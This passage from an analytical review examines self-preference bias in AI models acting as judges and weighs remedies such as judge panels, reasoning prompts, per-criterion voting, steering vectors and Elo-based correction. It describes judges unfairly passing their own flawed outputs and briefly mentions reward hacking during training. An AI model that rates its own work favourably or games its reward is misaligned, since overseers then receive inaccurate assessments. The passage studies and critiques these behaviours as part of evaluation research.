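GPT-5's own vote on the panel can account for much of its remaining ratio of 4.18, even if the other judges don't favour its code. Suppose GPT-5 wrongly passes 38% of its own failed tests and 1.9% of unrelated models', while each of the other four judges independently passes 20%, whoever wrote the program. With three votes needed for a majority, the panel would wrongly pass 8.6% of GPT-5's failed tests and 3.0% of the unrelated models', a ratio of 2.8.

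The rest may come from bugs that are hard for any judge to see. The results for Gemma and Llama support this. The panel was less than half as likely to pass their failing code as failing code from unrelated models, presumably because models that are weaker at coding make more obvious mistakes. Leaving GPT-5 out of the panel would be a cleaner test. If the ratio for its code stayed well above 1, GPT-5's own vote could not be the reason.

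Pombal and colleagues suggest that shared errors also contribute to the remaining bias. When all twelve models fail a criterion, the correct verdict is always "not met", so agreement above chance means that judges are making the same mistakes. On an index where chance is 0, agreement on those criteria was 0.15 for code and 0.31 for instructions, though the second figure comes from only 60 outputs. But mistakes that judges make about all models' outputs raise both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. Shared errors can therefore explain the remaining bias only if judges share more mistakes about one member's outputs than about other models'.

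The paper also concludes that having accurate panel members does most to reduce the bias, and that having members from different model families matters less. Its regression over 2,497 possible panels doesn't support this. The regression predicts the members' average bias when they judge alone, not the bias of the panel's vote, and panels with more accurate members were *more* biased by that measure.

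A related remedy is to drop the criteria on which judges disagree. Pombal and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference on IFEval, as we would expect if the bias came from poor judgement on hard cases. However, judges also disagree when one of them is alone in wrongly passing its own output. Dropping the disputed criteria removes biased verdicts whatever their cause, so the result is useful to benchmark designers but is weak evidence about what causes the bias.

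### Reasoning before the verdict

If judges favour their own answers because they rely on a quick impression of style, writing out their reasoning first should reduce the bias. It should also help a judge that would otherwise guess. But a judge that reworks the problem may repeat its original mistake, and then reasoning would increase the bias.

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues reported that reasoning reduced self-preference on wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their stand-in control and found the benefit inconsistent. The table averages their results for the five judges they tested both ways.

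| Task | Votes for own losing answer, immediate verdict | After reasoning | Excess over stand-ins, immediate verdict (points) | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (MMLU) | 56.3% | 60.2% | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 37.8% | 36.9% | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 30.9% | 28.7% | 4.8 | 2.1 |

With reasoning, all five judges were less partial to their own answers on the factual questions, as measured by the excess over stand-ins. Roytburg and colleagues say that self-preference rose on these questions, which is true of the votes for losing answers, since the judges chose wrong answers slightly more often. In mathematics, the votes hardly changed, but the excess grew.

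This pattern suggests that reasoning weakens one cause of the bias and strengthens another. On factual questions, it may draw the judge's attention away from familiar wording. In mathematics, it lets the judge repeat its own mistake, which it has little chance to do when it gives a verdict immediately. But the mathematics result depends mostly on two judges. Qwen2.5-14B's excess rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points and Qwen2.5-7B's from 9.4 to 18.9, while Qwen2.5-32B's fell. The two sets of runs also cover very different numbers of losing answers (58 and 591 for Llama-3.3-70B on factual questions), so differences in the questions may explain part of the change.

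Pombal and colleagues varied how much reasoning two newer judges did on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, with wide intervals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 84% accurate with a ratio of 0.98 at its default setting, and 92% accurate with a ratio of about 1.6 at all three reasoning levels. These intervals also overlap, but a judge can become more accurate while its ratio rises. Suppose a judge used to pass 10% of every model's failures, including its own, and now passes 6% of its own and 4% of other models'. It makes fewer mistakes about both, but its ratio has risen from 1 to 1.5. A judge that corrects its errors about other models' work but repeats its errors about its own would show the same pattern.

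Reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4's bias more clearly in the tests where the texts were labeled with names. But in those tests the model often declined to choose, which it can't do when it isn't told which text is its own.

### One quality at a time

Yang and colleagues have the judge choose the better of two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins on at least three of the five criteria wins overall. They reason that one appealing feature, such as the judge's own way of formatting, can sway the judge's general impression more easily than its decision on a specific criterion such as accuracy.

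Yang and colleagues tried this on four models with high measured bias and report an average reduction of 31.5%. Most of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.31 to about 0.09. The average reduction for the other three (DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models) was only 10% to 19%, depending on how Yang and colleagues calculated the 31.5%. Asking the same judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse, so extra reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain why the separate questions help.

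The result fits an explanation based on style, whether the judge recognises the style as its own or just likes it. The amount of self-preference the method removed is harder to determine, because Yang and colleagues describe the original procedure in one place as a choice between two answers and in another as separate scores for each. The comparison may therefore involve more than one change.

The measured bias can also fall because a judge becomes less consistent, since an answer counts as a win only if the judge picks it in both orders. If half of LongCat's consistent verdicts started to depend on the order, its rate of choosing itself would fall from 74% to 37% and the baseline from 43% to about 22%. The measured bias would halve without any change in which model it favoured. The judges could still pick out clearly better answers after the change, but that doesn't rule out a loss of consistency,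 because order matters most when two answers are close. Comparing the share of consistent verdicts before and after the change would show whether this happened.

### Steering the judge's internal activity

A more direct approach is to find the bias inside the model and subtract it. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge:

1. Llama and GPT-3.5 each summarised 1,000 news articles. Llama judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs where the order decided the verdict.
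2. Three models from other families voted on which summary was better. This sorted Llama's verdicts into undeserved votes for itself, deserved votes for itself, and correct votes for GPT-3.5.
3. The researchers recorded Llama's internal activity at the last ten tokens of biased and unbiased examples. They averaged each group and subtracted the biased average from the unbiased one. The result is a steering vector.
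4. They added a small multiple of this vector to the activity in a middle layer while Llama judged.

They also made a second kind of vector by gradient descent, adjusting it step by step to make the unbiased verdict more probable and the biased one less so. For comparison, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a copy of Llama on preferred and rejected verdicts. The table shows the share of verdicts that each method reversed. An ideal remedy would reverse all the biased verdicts and none of the others.

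| Method | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, no authorship labels | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, with labels | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Learned vector, no labels | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Learned vector, with labels | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Further training (DPO) | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the undeserved votes, but they also did a lot of damage. A judge that always voted for GPT-3.5 would score 100%, 100% and 0%, and the averaged vectors come close to those scores. They seem to make Llama vote for GPT-3.5's summary regardless of which summary is better.

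The net effect on accuracy depends on how common each kind of vote is. If 30 of Llama's 100 verdicts are undeserved votes for itself, 40 are deserved votes for itself and 30 are correct votes for GPT-3.5, it starts with 70 correct verdicts. The averaged vector without labels would leave it with about 57. DPO corrects only half of the undeserved votes, but would leave it with about 78. DPO probably preserved more of the correct verdicts partly because its training used examples of all three kinds.

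A prompt warning Llama about self-preference corrected none of the undeserved votes. (The published figures for the other two groups, 100% and 88%, look like shares of votes preserved, since a warning that corrected nothing would hardly reverse every deserved vote.)

If Llama's recognition of its own summary added to its preference for that summary independently of quality, removing that effect should have left most deserved votes in place, because Llama would still have preferred the better summary. Barzdukas and colleagues infer that self-preference involves several directions in the model's activity, or a pattern that no single direction can capture. The same process may also have produced both deserved and undeserved votes, as would happen if Llama could barely tell which summary was better.

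### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, leave the judges as they are and correct their scores afterwards. Each of ten models judges all ten models' answers in pairs, and each judge's votes produce a set of Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. After every comparison a rating changes by

K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result follows from the current ratings, and K sets how much one comparison counts. With K at 32, a win between equally rated models adds 16 points.

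A small neural network adjusts both K and the result. It compares the two answers with each other and with the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can discount a win by an answer that resembles the judge's. If it cut K to 20 and the result to 0.7, that win would add only 4 points. Zhang and colleagues trained the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges, without using human verdicts.

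They then applied the correction unchanged to 100 new prompts with human preferences. Before the correction, the judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the ratings that other judges gave them. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. The variation in the judges' ratings for each model also fell by between 38% and 76%.

The training rewards closer agreement, so that agreement is weak evidence that the ratings are fairer. The rise in average correlation with human rankings, from 0.65 to 0.81, is better evidence. Part of that gain could come from pooling ten judges, which cancels out individual quirks of every kind. The network would have to beat a plain average of the judges' ratings to show that it corrects self-preference in particular.

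The method assumes that the judges' biases differ. On Arena-Hard they did, with GLM-4-Flash overrating itself by 90% and GPT-4o underrating itself by 38%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the correction may reinforce it, and that the correction may make an unusually good judge worse.

### When verdicts feed revision or training

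A biased verdict on a leaderboard affects one ranking, but bias can accumulate when a model's verdicts decide how it revises a draft or what it learns next, because each round starts from the results of the last. Suppose an outside reviewer finds half of the remaining faults in a draft each round, while the model itself finds 40%. After three rounds of revision, 12.5% of the original faults remain with the outside reviewer and 21.6% with the model. If the model misses a fault because it keeps making the same mistake, that fault may survive any number of rounds.

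An early study, *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), found that models amplify their bias when they repeatedly refine their own output. The later revision experiment found no sign of self-preference when models reviewed edits to their own drafts. But it tested only a single edit, so it can't show whether a bias grows over several rounds.

In training, even a very small bias can add up. Suppose half of a model's answers open with a caveat that makes them neither better nor worse. A judge accepts 52% of the answers with a caveat and 48% of those without, and the model trains on the accepted answers until it reproduces the same mix. The share with a caveat after one round is

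(0.50 × 0.52) / (0.50 × 0.52 + 0.50 × 0.48) = 0.52

The figure is 54% after two rounds, 69% after ten, and 92% after thirty, though no single verdict looks unreasonable. If the model is also the judge, its preference for caveats may grow as it uses them more often, which would speed up the increase.

A judge that errs at random would accept both kinds of answer equally often, so the share would stay at 50%. Random errors slow learning but don't push it in any direction. Errors that consistently favor one kind of answer therefore matter more for training, and the stand-in control measures only part of that bias. It leaves out any preference for caveats that all chatbots share, even though that preference would still change the trained model.

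Developers already use verdicts on yes/no criteria as rewards in training. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make such training stall sooner and to speed up reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without getting better at the task. They did not test this. The closest experiment described so far is Li and colleagues' variant with students trained on a teacher's choices, which covered only one round of training.

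To test directly whether the bias accumulates during training, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on its own verdicts and the other on the verdicts of an equally accurate judge from another model family. After every round, they could measure the quality of both copies using an answer key or human raters. The bias would be accumulating if the first copy's scores for its own outputs kept rising while its measured quality fell behind the second copy's.

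### Correcting bias or correcting noise

Roytburg and colleagues warn that current remedies may be correcting noise. Most of the votes that earlier studies counted as self-preference also went to stand-ins, so a remedy developed from those votes will mostly be based on cases where authorship made no difference. The warning also applies to their own earlier work. Five of the six researchers had worked on *Breaking the Mirror*, which derived its steering vectors from undeserved votes without a stand-in control.

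For example, suppose a judge guesses, voting for its own losing answers 50% of the time and for stand-ins 50% of the time. A developer who looks only at the first figure applies a remedy that lowers it to 20% and reports that self-preference has fallen by more than half. If the judge still votes for stand-ins 50% of the time, it now has a 30-point bias against its own answers, where before it had none. Because it can't tell good answers from bad ones, it will probably also vote for its own winning answers only 20% of the time.

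Developers can detect this by measuring votes for stand-ins and for the judge's own winning answers before and after the change. If votes for losing answers fall equally for all authors, the judge has become better at spotting bad answers. If they fall only for the judge's own losing answers, the remedy has reduced favouritism. Once that rate drops below the rate for stand-ins, the judge is biased against its own answers.
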